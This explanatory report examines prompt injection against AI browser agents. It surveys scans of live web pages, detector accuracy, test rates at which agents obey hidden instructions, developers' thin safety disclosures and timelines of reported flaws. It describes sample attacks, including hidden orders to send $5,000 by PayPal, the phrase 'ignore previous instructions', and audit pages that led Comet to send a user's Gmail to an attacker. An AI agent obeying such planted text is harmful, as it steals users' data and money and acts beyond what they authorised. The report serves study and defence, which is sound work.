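2. A user's agent reads the page.
3. The agent obeys the text and buys the gift card.
4. The user loses money because nobody cancels or refunds the purchase.

Hostile text can exist without an agent reading it, and an agent can read it without obeying it. Researchers have direct evidence of hostile text and of an agent reading it, but the published evidence that agents obey such text comes from tests.

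### Hostile text on live pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and other pages that only discussed prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

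Few of these injections look like attempts to steal from anyone. Website operators had added 81% of them to their own sites. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers, and thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems or to identify bots. Only 220 came through comments and similar posts, the route the attacker used in Maria's case.

The earlier estimate of 18,000 hijacked users a year among a million assumed one hostile page in 10,000. At one in 124,000, the estimate falls to about 1,500, even counting every injection as a real attack. The new figure is still rough, because agents don't visit pages at random and Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where Zenity planted its comment.

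In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It mostly found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. One page tried to lure agents to another page that streamed endless text. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, but Google saw few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no starting number, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

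The clearest attempts to take money appear in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. One hidden instruction told agents to open a PayPal link and send $5,000. Others told them to make a donation, buy running shoes or purchase a subscription. The PayPal account was called "shiftypumpkin", so the $5,000 instruction may have been a prank, but an agent that obeyed it would have sent real money. Unit 42 describes the technique as "actively weaponized" but does not report that any agent paid. Across all its detections, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

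Other security companies have found similar text. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists examples that Forcepoint's researchers found on live sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes from the Forcepoint and Google reports that the web is slowly filling with traps for agents. That is a fair description of the pages, but it leaves open whether any of these attacks has succeeded against an agent.

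Scans like these probably miss the more skilled attackers. Both Common Crawl studies searched for known phrases, which an attacker can avoid. The fake login pages in *LoginTrap*, for example, presented logging in as necessary to continue. Unit 42 also found a page whose script assembled its instructions after a delay, so a scan could finish before they appeared. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* that one of the Black Hat attacks used a hidden command in Hebrew, which a search for English phrases would not find.

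### Pages that a working agent has read

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read, so they did not have to guess which pages agents visit. They collected the pages from 1 September 2025 to 21 September 2026. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes Comet.

The agent checked pages with an AI classifier and 25 text patterns. The researchers kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages the classifier flagged and sampled up to 3,000 pattern matches a day, for a total of about 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models check each page twice for an instruction meant to redirect the agent, and kept pages with at least four yes votes out of six. About 5% (58,036 pages) passed.

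To protect privacy, the researchers rewrote the text around each injection and replaced real names, but left the injection unchanged. They also made a copy of each page without the injection. After further quality checks, they had 32,187 pairs of pages based on injections from live websites. Another 6,488 pairs use injections from an older benchmark, BrowseSafe. The following table covers all 38,675 pairs.

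| Attacker's goal | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the agent take an unauthorised action | 16,707 | 43% |
| Disrupt the user's task | 12,995 | 34% |
| Steal data | 6,887 | 18% |
| Spread false information | 1,209 | 3% |
| Make a lasting change | 734 | 2% |
| Spread the attack further | 143 | 0.4% |

These goals are more threatening than the pranks in the Common Crawl studies. But the table counts instructions by what they were meant to do, so it includes clumsy ones that few agents would follow.

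The attackers' methods also differ from what the web scans looked for. The text tries to give the model a new role in 25% of pairs and leads it through several stages in 22%. Only 11% are of the type that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Some of the others may use similar words, but a search for such phrases would probably miss many of them.

News sites and blogs account for 36% of the pairs from live websites, shared documents for 17% and forums for 15%. Marketplaces account for only 3%, and 69 pairs come from checkout pages. Shopping can still be unsafe, because an agent that reads a malicious blog post can then open a shop where the user is logged in.

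The collection cannot show how often a user's agent encounters hostile text, because it contains only suspicious pages and the researchers sampled some of them. Some of the text may also come from people testing agents. For example, Chen and colleagues found new injections in the style of InjecAgent, an academic benchmark for attacks on AI agents.

### How well detectors spot the text

Chen and colleagues then asked AI models whether each page in the 9,175 pairs set aside for testing contained an injection. The table gives results for the pages' HTML code. The share of hostile pages caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

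| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 98% | 20.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 99% | 25.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, had an advantage over the general models because the researchers trained it on other pages from the same collection. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.40% when it read the pages as simplified text.

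False alarms matter because hostile pages are rare. If an agent reads 50 pages a day, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag about seven of them every day, and BrowseSafe-Guard would wrongly flag about 250 a year. If hostile pages are as rare as they are in Common Crawl, the agent would meet one about once in seven years. Nearly every alarm would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

The detectors may also do worse against attacks that nobody has noticed, because the collection contains only injections that the deployed agent's classifier or text patterns caught.

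### Whether agents obey it

Most of the hostile text now on the web would probably fail against current agents. Chen and colleagues replayed injections unchanged in a closed test environment, using seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. The injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections from their own collection. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of tests when they received plain text, and the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

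These rates are low largely because the attackers made little effort. When a program rewrote each failed injection and tried again, up to 64 times, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models. Only 8% of attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded when they had to change something in the test environment, such as a file or message.

In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as hostile in the separate detection test. A model that can detect an injection when asked directly may therefore still follow it while working on a task.

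All of these results come from tests. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the deployed agent obeyed the injections it read, or whether any user lost anything.

### The nearest case to a confirmed loss

Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) describes the closest case the search found, a cryptocurrency theft in June 2026. A user who goes by Alex asked ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another, and its answer linked to a fake website. Alex connected his wallet and approved unlimited spending. The scammers took about 1.9 million tokens, a loss he put at roughly $2.1 million.

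The loss appears in public blockchain records. ChatGPT supplied the link, but Alex opened it and signed the approval himself, so this was not a hijack of a browser agent. Exame does not report that anyone had planted instructions for ChatGPT.

### How a demonstration becomes an incident

Some news reports describe hostile text as if it had already taken control of agents. AI News (2026) wrote that public web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google's article describes such text on web pages but reports no hijacked agents.

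The OECD monitor's entry on the Black Hat research records harm to users. Its AI-generated explanation describes the research as a proof of concept, but classifies the event as an AI incident because "the harm is realized, not just potential", citing the spam sent to WhatsApp contacts. Those messages were part of Zenity's demonstration. The page carries a notice that the monitor's information does not represent the OECD's official views, but someone copying the entry into a dataset could easily leave the notice out.

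Headlines make such mistakes more likely. Antipov's Russian headline says that the agent has already spent all the user's money on online marketplaces and sent spam to every contact, but in Zenity's shopping demonstration the agent ordered one tablet.

### Why a real hijack could go unnoticed

A real hijack could also be recorded as ordinary fraud. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, said in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that once a customer has logged in, the retailer assumes the customer is making the purchases.

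Users may also fail to notice an attack, because the agent can still complete the task they gave it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent did so in 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed something in the test environment.

A victim who finds an unfamiliar card payment will probably suspect a stolen card number. The bank may refund the payment and replace the card without asking whether the customer uses a browser agent. By then, the attacker may have removed the text from the page.

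The agent's developer can best recognise a hijack because its records may show both the page the agent read and the commands that followed. BrowseSafe++ shows that a company can search a year of such records for hostile text. The company could also check what the agent did after reading that text, but outsiders can't, and the company may not have to report what it finds.

The lack of confirmed cases may be only weak evidence that attacks aren't happening. If 1,000 hijacks happened in a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of someone recognising it and making it public, the chance that none became public would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that chance were one in 20 for each hijack, about 50 cases would become public, and it would be almost impossible for none to.

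The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against conspicuous attacks than against quiet ones. If hijacked agents were sending phishing messages to whole address books, many recipients would complain, but a copied email or one altered delivery address could easily escape notice.

### Why thieves may still prefer to fool people

There may also be few victims because thieves have easier ways to make money. Google argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that prompt injection used to be difficult, and unreliable even when it worked.

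Scammers also have more to gain from prompt injection when more people use agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 customers visit a fake shop and one in 200 sends a browser agent. If 4% of those 500 agents obey a hidden instruction, the scammer hijacks 20. If the shop also fools one in 1,000 of the people who browse it themselves, it gets about 100 more victims without any prompt injection. But if one customer in 20 sends an agent, the same instruction hijacks 200. Hijacked agents could therefore quickly come to outnumber deceived people as Google and others add agents to ordinary browsers.

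Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate more of their work. Scammers can also target people and AI systems with the same page. Unit 42 found a page selling "military glasses" that showed human visitors a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed ad reviewer, but adding the text takes very little effort, so scammers may do it long before it earns them much.

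## What do developers publish about the safety of browser agents?

Most developers publish little about how their browser agents perform in safety tests. The main survey of what they do publish is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They found no public information in 60% of the safety fields they checked for browser agents. A buyer can usually find out what an agent costs and what it can do, but not how often it follows malicious instructions on a web page.

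### How the team compiled the Index

The AI Agent Index covers 12 chat agents, 13 agents for businesses and five browser agents. Its team chose these 30 products from a list of 95 candidates compiled with AI research tools. Each product had to work with little supervision, carry out multi-step tasks, change things outside the chat and be available to the public. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for instance through a company valuation of at least $1 billion.

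Each product's entry has 45 fields, on topics from price to emergency stop. Eight concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (isolating the agent from other systems), the types of risk evaluated, internal test results, third-party tests, benchmark results, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and known incidents. Seven of the authors filled in the fields from information public by 31 December 2025, and a second person checked each one. They did not test the agents, so an entry can list a safeguard that doesn't work.

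The team wrote to developers on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January 2026 to correct the drafts. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. So for most entries, the developer had not confirmed the details or filled the gaps.

### What was missing

The team found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 products. Safety fields make up 18% of the fields in the Index but 59% of the empty ones. The developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and the team found no information about third-party testing for 23 products. Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine products.

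Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card covering the agent itself. None of them is among the AI Agent Index's five browser agents, although ChatGPT Agent works in a remote browser. According to the Index's *Further Details*, these four were also the only ones among the 13 most autonomous agents with any published safety evaluation of the agent.

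Some of these counts depend on judgement. The paper counts 23 products with no third-party testing information, so seven should have some, but it names only three with documented testing. Claude Code is not among the three, although its entry lists an outside benchmark. The paper also counts four agents with their own system card in one place and two in another. Claude Code probably explains part of that difference, because its entry draws on the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents. Claude Code's entry is the only one with all eight safety fields filled, and it relies heavily on that report about a model.

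For browser agents, 24 of the 40 safety fields (60%) were empty, compared with 66% for business agents and 44% for chat agents. The University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 64% for browser agents. Its number of products with known incidents also differs from the paper's count of eight. No whole number of fields out of 40 comes to 64%, so the press release probably used an earlier count with a different number of fields. The paper's current version is the better source.

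An earlier edition of the Index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), documented 67 agents and found a similar gap, with ample information about what the agents could do but little about their safety. The two editions don't show whether disclosure has improved, because the team chose the products differently the second time and kept only nine fields unchanged.

Five browser agents are also a very small sample, so a single field changes the category's figure by 2.5 percentage points. Two of the five, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop, are included because the category also covers agents that operate phones and desktop computers. The other three, Comet, Opera Neon and Atlas, are AI browsers, and OpenAI has since retired Atlas. The Index has no separate entries for Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome or Copilot in Edge.

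Generalizing about browser agents is also risky because the sample is small. The *2025 AI Agent Index* describes them as operating at autonomy levels L4 to L5, where the user only approves or observes. Comet fits this description best, but the Index's entry for Opera Neon gives L3, and a chart in the conference version places Atlas at L2 to L4.

### The case of Comet

The AI Agent Index chose Comet as its case study of a browser agent because of public interest in the product. It found that Comet combined the highest autonomy in the Index with minimal safety disclosure. The table below compares the safety fields in the Index's entries for Comet and Opera Neon.

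| Safety field | Comet | Opera Neon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails | Protections against prompt injection, including the BrowseSafe detector | Checks for malicious prompts, pauses before transactions and downloads, and blocks on high-risk pages such as banks |
| Sandboxing | None found | A remote virtual machine for one function; the browsing agent runs in the user's browser |
| Types of risk evaluated | Prompt injection from web content | None found |
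| Internal test results | None found | None found |
| Third-party tests | None found | None found |
| Benchmark results | None found | None found |
| Bug bounty | Yes | Yes |
| Known incidents | Brave's prompt injection attack and a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer | A prompt injection flaw reported through a bug bounty platform |

Each browser has four empty fields out of eight. If the website's entries match the paper's count, the other three browser agents have 16 empty fields between them, an average of more than five each. Comet would then have slightly fewer empty fields than the average browser agent, although the Cambridge press release describes it as one of the least transparent.

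The criticism of Comet is still reasonable, because counting filled fields gives each one the same weight. The missing test results would show a buyer how well Comet resists attacks, while a bug bounty only gives researchers a reason to look for flaws. Comet's incidents field is also filled partly because Brave, a competitor, attacked the browser and published what it found. An agent that nobody had attacked would have fewer filled fields and look less transparent.

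Comet's entry lists compliance with established standards, including SOC 2 and PCI. SOC 2 is an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and PCI covers the handling of payment cards. Both matter to business buyers, but neither requires testing whether the agent will follow instructions hidden in a product review.

The entry may also be out of date on whether Comet asks for approval. The annotators wrote that the agent didn't seem to pause for the user and that they had not seen it request approval. But *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, published in November 2025 on the AI website of India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that Comet now requires explicit permission before logging in or completing a purchase. The annotators may have tried an earlier version, or their tasks may never have triggered the request. A published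 test of the confirmation step would settle the question.

### The audit that the Index could not see

An empty field means that the team found no public information, so the developer may still have done testing. The Index uses "None" for a confirmed absence and "None found" when a search found nothing.

The Index's entry for Comet, for example, has "None found" for third-party tests, but Perplexity had hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack the browser's assistant in April 2025, about three months before launch. Trail of Bits published the audit on 20 February 2026, after the Index's cut-off date, in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

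The auditors first mapped how data could move between the user's computer, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers. Data could move through the assistant's tools for opening web addresses, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history. The auditors then wrote web pages that made the assistant misuse these tools. In each attack, the user asked the assistant to summarize a page, and it sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

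One page, disguised as an abuse check, told the assistant to visit a second page and copy all its text for verification, but the second page redirected to Gmail. Another imitated a user message authorising the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site. A third threatened to shut the assistant down for poor performance. This threat contained several accidental spelling mistakes, and when the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Testing only one version of each attack may therefore give a badly misleading result.

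Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credited the auditors with helping the company find and close these gaps before launch. Brave's attack, published in August 2025, nevertheless followed much the same pattern, with a request for a summary exposing data from the user's Gmail. Perplexity may have blocked the auditors' particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and doesn't report retesting the repaired version, so its article doesn't show how much the repairs helped.

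Perplexity knew about the audit when the Index team invited corrections. The team promised to keep all correspondence confidential, so it is unknown whether Perplexity replied. A secret audit was not much more useful to a buyer in 2025 than no audit. In the Cambridge press release, Staufer warns that without proper disclosures, vulnerabilities may come to light only when someone exploits them, though this one became public another way.

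### Why a report on the model does not cover the product

A developer builds a browser agent by adding software to a language model. The software controls which pages and accounts the model can read, what it can click, what it remembers and when it must ask the user. The company that made the model may have tested it before that software existed, or without knowing how another company would use the model.

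If a model's system card reports that 1% of injected instructions succeed, the rate could still be higher or lower in a product that uses the model. A successful attack would do far more damage to an agent's user if the agent has access to their mailbox, a memory of earlier chats and permission to pay than if it only reads a single page and can't type anything.

Zenity's attacks exploited such additions, including the scripts that Claude in Chrome could run, the browsing history that some agents consult and Comet's access to an unlocked password vault. Success rates in the controlled tests also depended on the agent and its safeguards as well as the model. Results for the model alone are still useful, because a product built on a more resistant model starts out safer, but they can't replace a test of the finished agent.

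A buyer may not know which model's report to read. The Index's annotators were unsure which model Comet used. Opera says Neon chooses between models, mainly from OpenAI and Google, depending on the task, and that the mix can change over time, so a system card that applies now might not apply later.

Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers may be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model. They trace part of the problem to how companies divide the work. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software in ChatGPT Agent, so it can test them together. A company that builds on someone else's model can't inspect how that model was trained, and the model's maker can't anticipate every product that will use it. Each can reasonably point to the other's documents, and the combined system may go untested.

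A report on a product can cover risks specific to that product. OpenAI's July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, has a section on safeguards for such risks, including the agent's access to a terminal, where it can run commands on a computer. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the evaluations also cover hallucinations, bias, weapons and hacking. Much of that concerns what a user might do with the agent, so a reader worried about hijacking has to look for the prompt injection results.

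### What a useful disclosure would contain

Staufer and colleagues want developers to publish system cards for their agents and to document publicly how the agents are sandboxed and how they behave on other people's websites. Trail of Bits recommends that developers map data flows before launch, give agents only the access they need and test them regularly with hostile prompts. Publishing the results of that work would answer many of the questions that the attacks and tests described so far leave open.

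| What the developer would publish | What a buyer or researcher could check |
| --- | --- |
| The product version, models and settings tested | Whether the results apply to the agent they have installed |
| Every source the agent can read and every action it can take | Whether a hijacked agent could read private data and also send it out |
| The steps that need approval, and whether fixed code or the model enforces each one | Whether hostile text could talk the agent out of asking |
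| Attack tests, with the tasks, type of attacker, number of attempts and way of counting | Whether two success rates are comparable |
| Results with each safeguard switched on and off | How much protection is lost if the user changes a setting |
| Errors in tests without an attacker | How often the agent spends money or sends messages by mistake |
| Outside tests, with the tester, date, findings and any retest | Whether the repairs worked |
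| Known flaws and the version that fixed each one | Whether their own copy is still vulnerable |
| The records kept of the agent's actions, and for how long | Whether a victim could later prove what happened |

Developers already have much of this information. OpenAI, for example, must know which steps fixed rules block in its products, but Zenity had to spend days on Amazon's purchase button to infer one such rule. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to build test pages to find out which agents read frames from other sites. If developers published this information, researchers could spend their time checking whether it was true.

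Publishing an exact copy of a working attack would help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. Success rates and lists of permissions help them much less, because anyone can install a consumer agent and test it, and a developer can report how often an attack worked without publishing its wording. A more awkward problem is that disclosure may make a careful company look worse than a silent one. A developer that reports that 2% of attacks succeeded invites headlines, whereas a competitor that publishes no figure rarely attracts any.

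Even if developers published something in every category, buyers could still lack the detail they need to judge an agent's security. HubSpot, which makes business software, reports that an outside company tested the security of its Breeze agents, but according to Staufer and colleagues, it gives no method or results.

### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most about attacks on agents in the browser. Its 2026 browser test of Claude Opus 5 is closer to a product report than a test of the model alone would be, because it includes safeguards that customers can use. But Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork rather than the Chrome extension. The test also couldn't have revealed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in the extension itself.

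OpenAI's safety disclosures have shifted from individual products towards models. ChatGPT Agent got its own system card in 2025, but the Index team found none for Atlas. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described red-teaming, new training methods and other safeguards in a long social media post, as Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reported. The GPT-6 Astra system card of 2026 includes results for prompt injection and unauthorised transactions, but it gives no separate figure for browsing. Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser therefore can't tell how well it resists hostile pages.

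Google published a system card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, an earlier model that operates browsers and other software. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for the newer Gemini 3 models, although Google has been expanding access to auto browse.

Perplexity has published research on prompt injection, but it doesn't show how safe the company's Comet browser is. In November 2025, researchers from Perplexity and Purdue University released *BrowseSafe*, a synthetic set of hostile pages and a detector trained to recognise them. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* puts the detector's accuracy at just over 90%. Underhill (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that outside testers soon got some attacks past the detector. The larger BrowseSafe++ collection followed in 2026.

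Measuring how often Comet follows an attacker's instructions requires testing the whole browser, not just its detector. Comet's model might ignore an instruction that the detector missed, which would make Comet safer than the detector's accuracy suggests. But an attack might also arrive by a route the detector doesn't check, such as a link that puts the attacker's instructions straight into the user's request.

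Perplexity does not seem to have published such a test. A brief web search in October 2026 found no system card for its Comet browser and no results from the company's own attacks on it. The most informative public numbers come from Wang and colleagues' small test on imitation forms, in which Comet leaked private data in nearly every run. Perplexity could produce a much more reliable figure because it can test its own browser thousands of times.

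## Do flaws come to light only when someone exploits them?

The 2025 AI Agent Index's lead author, Leon Staufer, warned in the University of Cambridge press release that without proper safety disclosures, vulnerabilities "may only come to light when they are exploited". Browser agents are a reasonable test of this warning, because their developers have disclosed little about safety while outsiders have found many flaws. In the cases below, researchers reported the flaws and made them public. None of the researchers describes an earlier attack on a real user.

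How much these cases count against Staufer depends on how we read the word "may". It could mean that when developers stay silent, flaws normally surface through exploitation, or only that some flaws will surface no other way. The cases are strong evidence against the first reading, but they can't refute the second, because a list of flaws that researchers found leaves out the ones they missed.

"Exploited" here means used against someone who hasn't agreed to it. Researchers also use the word for their own tests, but in that sense Staufer's sentence would be true of nearly every flaw in this section and so uninformative.

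### How silence could keep a flaw hidden

Staufer's sentence doesn't explain its conclusion, but the gaps in the Index suggest possible reasons. If a developer publishes no test results, outsiders don't know which attacks its staff have tried, so they may repeat those attacks and overlook untried ones. Users who don't know an agent's limits may give it access to too many accounts. Without a public record of incidents, one developer can release an agent with a flaw that another has just fixed. Each of these gaps makes it more likely that a criminal will find a flaw first.

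This is plausible, but researchers have also found flaws in browser agents without the developer's notes, and developers of these agents have repeated a well-known mistake.

### What happened after researchers reported flaws

Most of the dates below come from the people who found the flaws. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, gives a day-by-day timeline for Brave's first attack on Comet, and LayerX gives one for ClaudeBleed. The dates of Zenity's reports come from SecurityWeek. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* covers ClaudeBleed independently, but Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment, so the account of Anthropic's exchange with LayerX comes largely from LayerX.

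| Flaw | Reported | Developer's first answer | Fix | Published | Did the fix hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brave's Reddit attack on Comet | 25 July 2025 | Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July | First attempt on 27 July; apparently complete by 13 August | 20 August 2025 | No; Brave later found that Comet was still open to this kind of attack |
| CometJacking | 27 August 2025 | Perplexity saw no security impact and marked it "Not Applicable" | LayerX lists none | October 2025 | No known fix |
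| Brave's screenshot attack on Comet | 1 October 2025 | Brave lists none | Brave lists none | 21 October 2025 | No known fix |
| Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic classified them as "informative" | None by publication, according to SecurityWeek | 5 August 2026 | No known fix |
| Zenity's attacks on Atlas | January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the report | OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas; SecurityWeek called the flaws unpatched | 5 August 2026 | Unknown; OpenAI planned to close Atlas on 9 August |
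| ClaudeBleed | 27 April 2026 | Anthropic called it a duplicate and promised a fix | Partial fix on 6 May 2026 | May 2026 | No; LayerX got around it |
| BragJack | Before January 2026 for Chrome | Developers paid bounties | Chrome in January 2026, Edge in July; Ankura reports fixes for all five products | September 2026 | No known bypass by late September |

Perplexity had a fix within two days of Brave's first report. A day later Brave retested it, found it incomplete and sent more details. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was closed, so it published its findings a week later. Further testing showed that Comet was still vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had fixed the vulnerability with Brave's help. Brave's update suggests that the fix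 covered, at most, the attack Brave had demonstrated.

PPC Land also says that Brave reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 August, which would mean Brave published it the same day. According to Brave's own timeline, Perplexity had 26 days before publication.

Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that a coming release would remove the code that accepted ClaudeBleed's commands, but the new version still contained it. AI Central says LayerX bypassed the fix within hours of its release, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says within a day. LayerX writes only "shortly after release", so the figure of three hours does not come from its own account. The Cloud Security Alliance says the bug is now closed.

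A similar dispute arose over Anthropic's extension in July. Manifold Security claimed that version 1.0.80, released on 7 July 2026, still contained two flaws it had reported, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. The vulnerable code had not changed in eight updates, and an attacker could use simulated clicks to pass a check meant to confirm that the user had clicked. Malwarebytes, apparently describing the same two reports, writes that Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both as resolved. A developer marking a report as resolved is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is fixed until someone else has retested the product.

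In the more encouraging case of BragJack, Google and Microsoft fixed the flaw before it was published. Хакер reports that the fixes are in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 and Edge 150.0.4078.48, so users can check whether their own copy has them. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that the researcher received $20,500 in total, including $7,000 each for the Chrome and Comet flaws. Flaws in the link between model and browser are easier to fix than prompt injection, although Anthropic's first fix for ClaudeBleed still missed the cause.

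### Why developers turn reports down

Perplexity's answer to CometJacking is hard to defend, because LayerX had already shown private data leaving the browser.

Anthropic labelled Zenity's reports "informative", which in bug bounty programmes usually means that a report contains useful information but doesn't call for a fix. Zenity Labs writes that its attack on the 1Password vault required no software vulnerability, because Comet was working within its intended capabilities. The staff who handle vulnerability reports look for a defect that a programmer can correct. A report of new wording that exploits a known weakness may not contain one, although the user loses just as much. The developer may still use the attack to train its model, but the researcher may never learn whether it did.

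Developers sometimes argue that the user accepted the risk. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that Forever Security found in the browsers inside five programming tools. In three of the tools, a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the user's disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their tools ask users whether they trust a project folder before working in it. Forever researcher Gal Weizman replied that everyone agrees because the tools are unusable otherwise.

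Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July 2026 but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later, apparently about the same weakness. The outcome may depend on how a researcher words the report or on who reads it. OpenAI hadn't answered Forever by 29 October, three months after its report, and hadn't fixed its Codex tool. The maker of Cursor fixed the flaw in that tool in three weeks but never replied. Programmers mainly use these browsers to preview their work, so these cases are better evidence of how companies handle reports than of how safely an agent shops.

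OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete injection attack. If developers act only on working attacks, researchers have to build them, and criminals could then copy them.

### Who went looking, and how soon

Outsiders are still looking for these flaws, which makes Staufer's warning look much weaker. Most of the reports above came from security companies or from Brave, a competitor. Some academics also study the flaws. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examines how agentic browsers and extensions break the separation between websites. None of these outsiders had a duty to the agents' users, and they could have spent the time on something else.

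Researchers have also concentrated on well-known products. Comet and Claude in Chrome come up repeatedly, while Fellou, a smaller AI browser, appears once. Brave reported Fellou's flaw on 20 August 2025 and published it two months later. Chaikin and Sahib list no reply or fix. Products with fewer users attract fewer researchers and perhaps fewer criminals.

A simple model shows why the developer's speed matters as well as the researcher's. It assumes, with invented numbers, that outside researchers take an average of six months to find a flaw and criminals take 24, and that each group's chance of finding it stays the same from month to month. Researchers then find flaws at four times the criminals' rate, so criminals find a flaw first in 20% of cases.

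If the developer fixes the flaw two days after the researcher reports it, the criminals' total chance of finding it in time remains about 20%. If the fix takes seven months, roughly the time between Zenity's report on Atlas and its publication, the chance that criminals find the flaw before the fix is:

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *e*^(−7/24)) ≈ 0.40

The 0.8 is the chance that researchers find the flaw first, and the expression in brackets is the chance that criminals then find it during the seven months. A slow repair doubles the risk, even though researchers are just as good at finding flaws as before.

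Staufer's warning may be too optimistic in assuming that exploitation at least brings a flaw to light, because a hijack that passes for ordinary fraud leaves the flaw hidden.

### What safety disclosure could have changed

In a safety disclosure, a developer describes its product's tests, limits and safeguards, whether or not anyone has reported a flaw. Vulnerability disclosure starts after someone finds a flaw and is mainly meant to get it fixed. Staufer's warning is about safety disclosure, while most known flaws in browser agents became public through vulnerability disclosure.

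The best evidence for the warning is an interface in Comet that Perplexity had not documented. The security company SquareX discovered that the interface could run commands on the user's computer. SquareX's Nishant Sharma explained in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that without documentation, his team couldn't be sure what the interface was for. If Perplexity had published a list of everything Comet's agent could do, outsiders could have questioned the interface from the start.

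SquareX reported its findings on 4 November 2025 and had received no reply when it published them, according to SecurityWeek. Perplexity then changed Comet without documenting that change either, so Sharma could only hope that it would not switch the interface back on without notice. The risk to ordinary users was limited because an attacker would first have had to take over one of Comet's extensions or break into Perplexity's systems.

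The Trail of Bits audit had exposed a user's Gmail through Comet, but it is less clear that publishing the audit earlier would have helped. Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025, and Brave reported a similar attack 16 days later without having seen the audit. If Perplexity had published the findings at launch, early users could have kept the agent away from their mailboxes, and other developers could have tested for the same weakness. But even without disclosure by Perplexity, this kind of attack became public about six weeks after launch.

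A system card would probably not have revealed ClaudeBleed. LayerX traced the flaw to a settings file that comes with every installed copy of the extension. Outsiders can't inspect an agent this way if it runs on the developer's own servers, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, so they depend much more on what the developer publishes.

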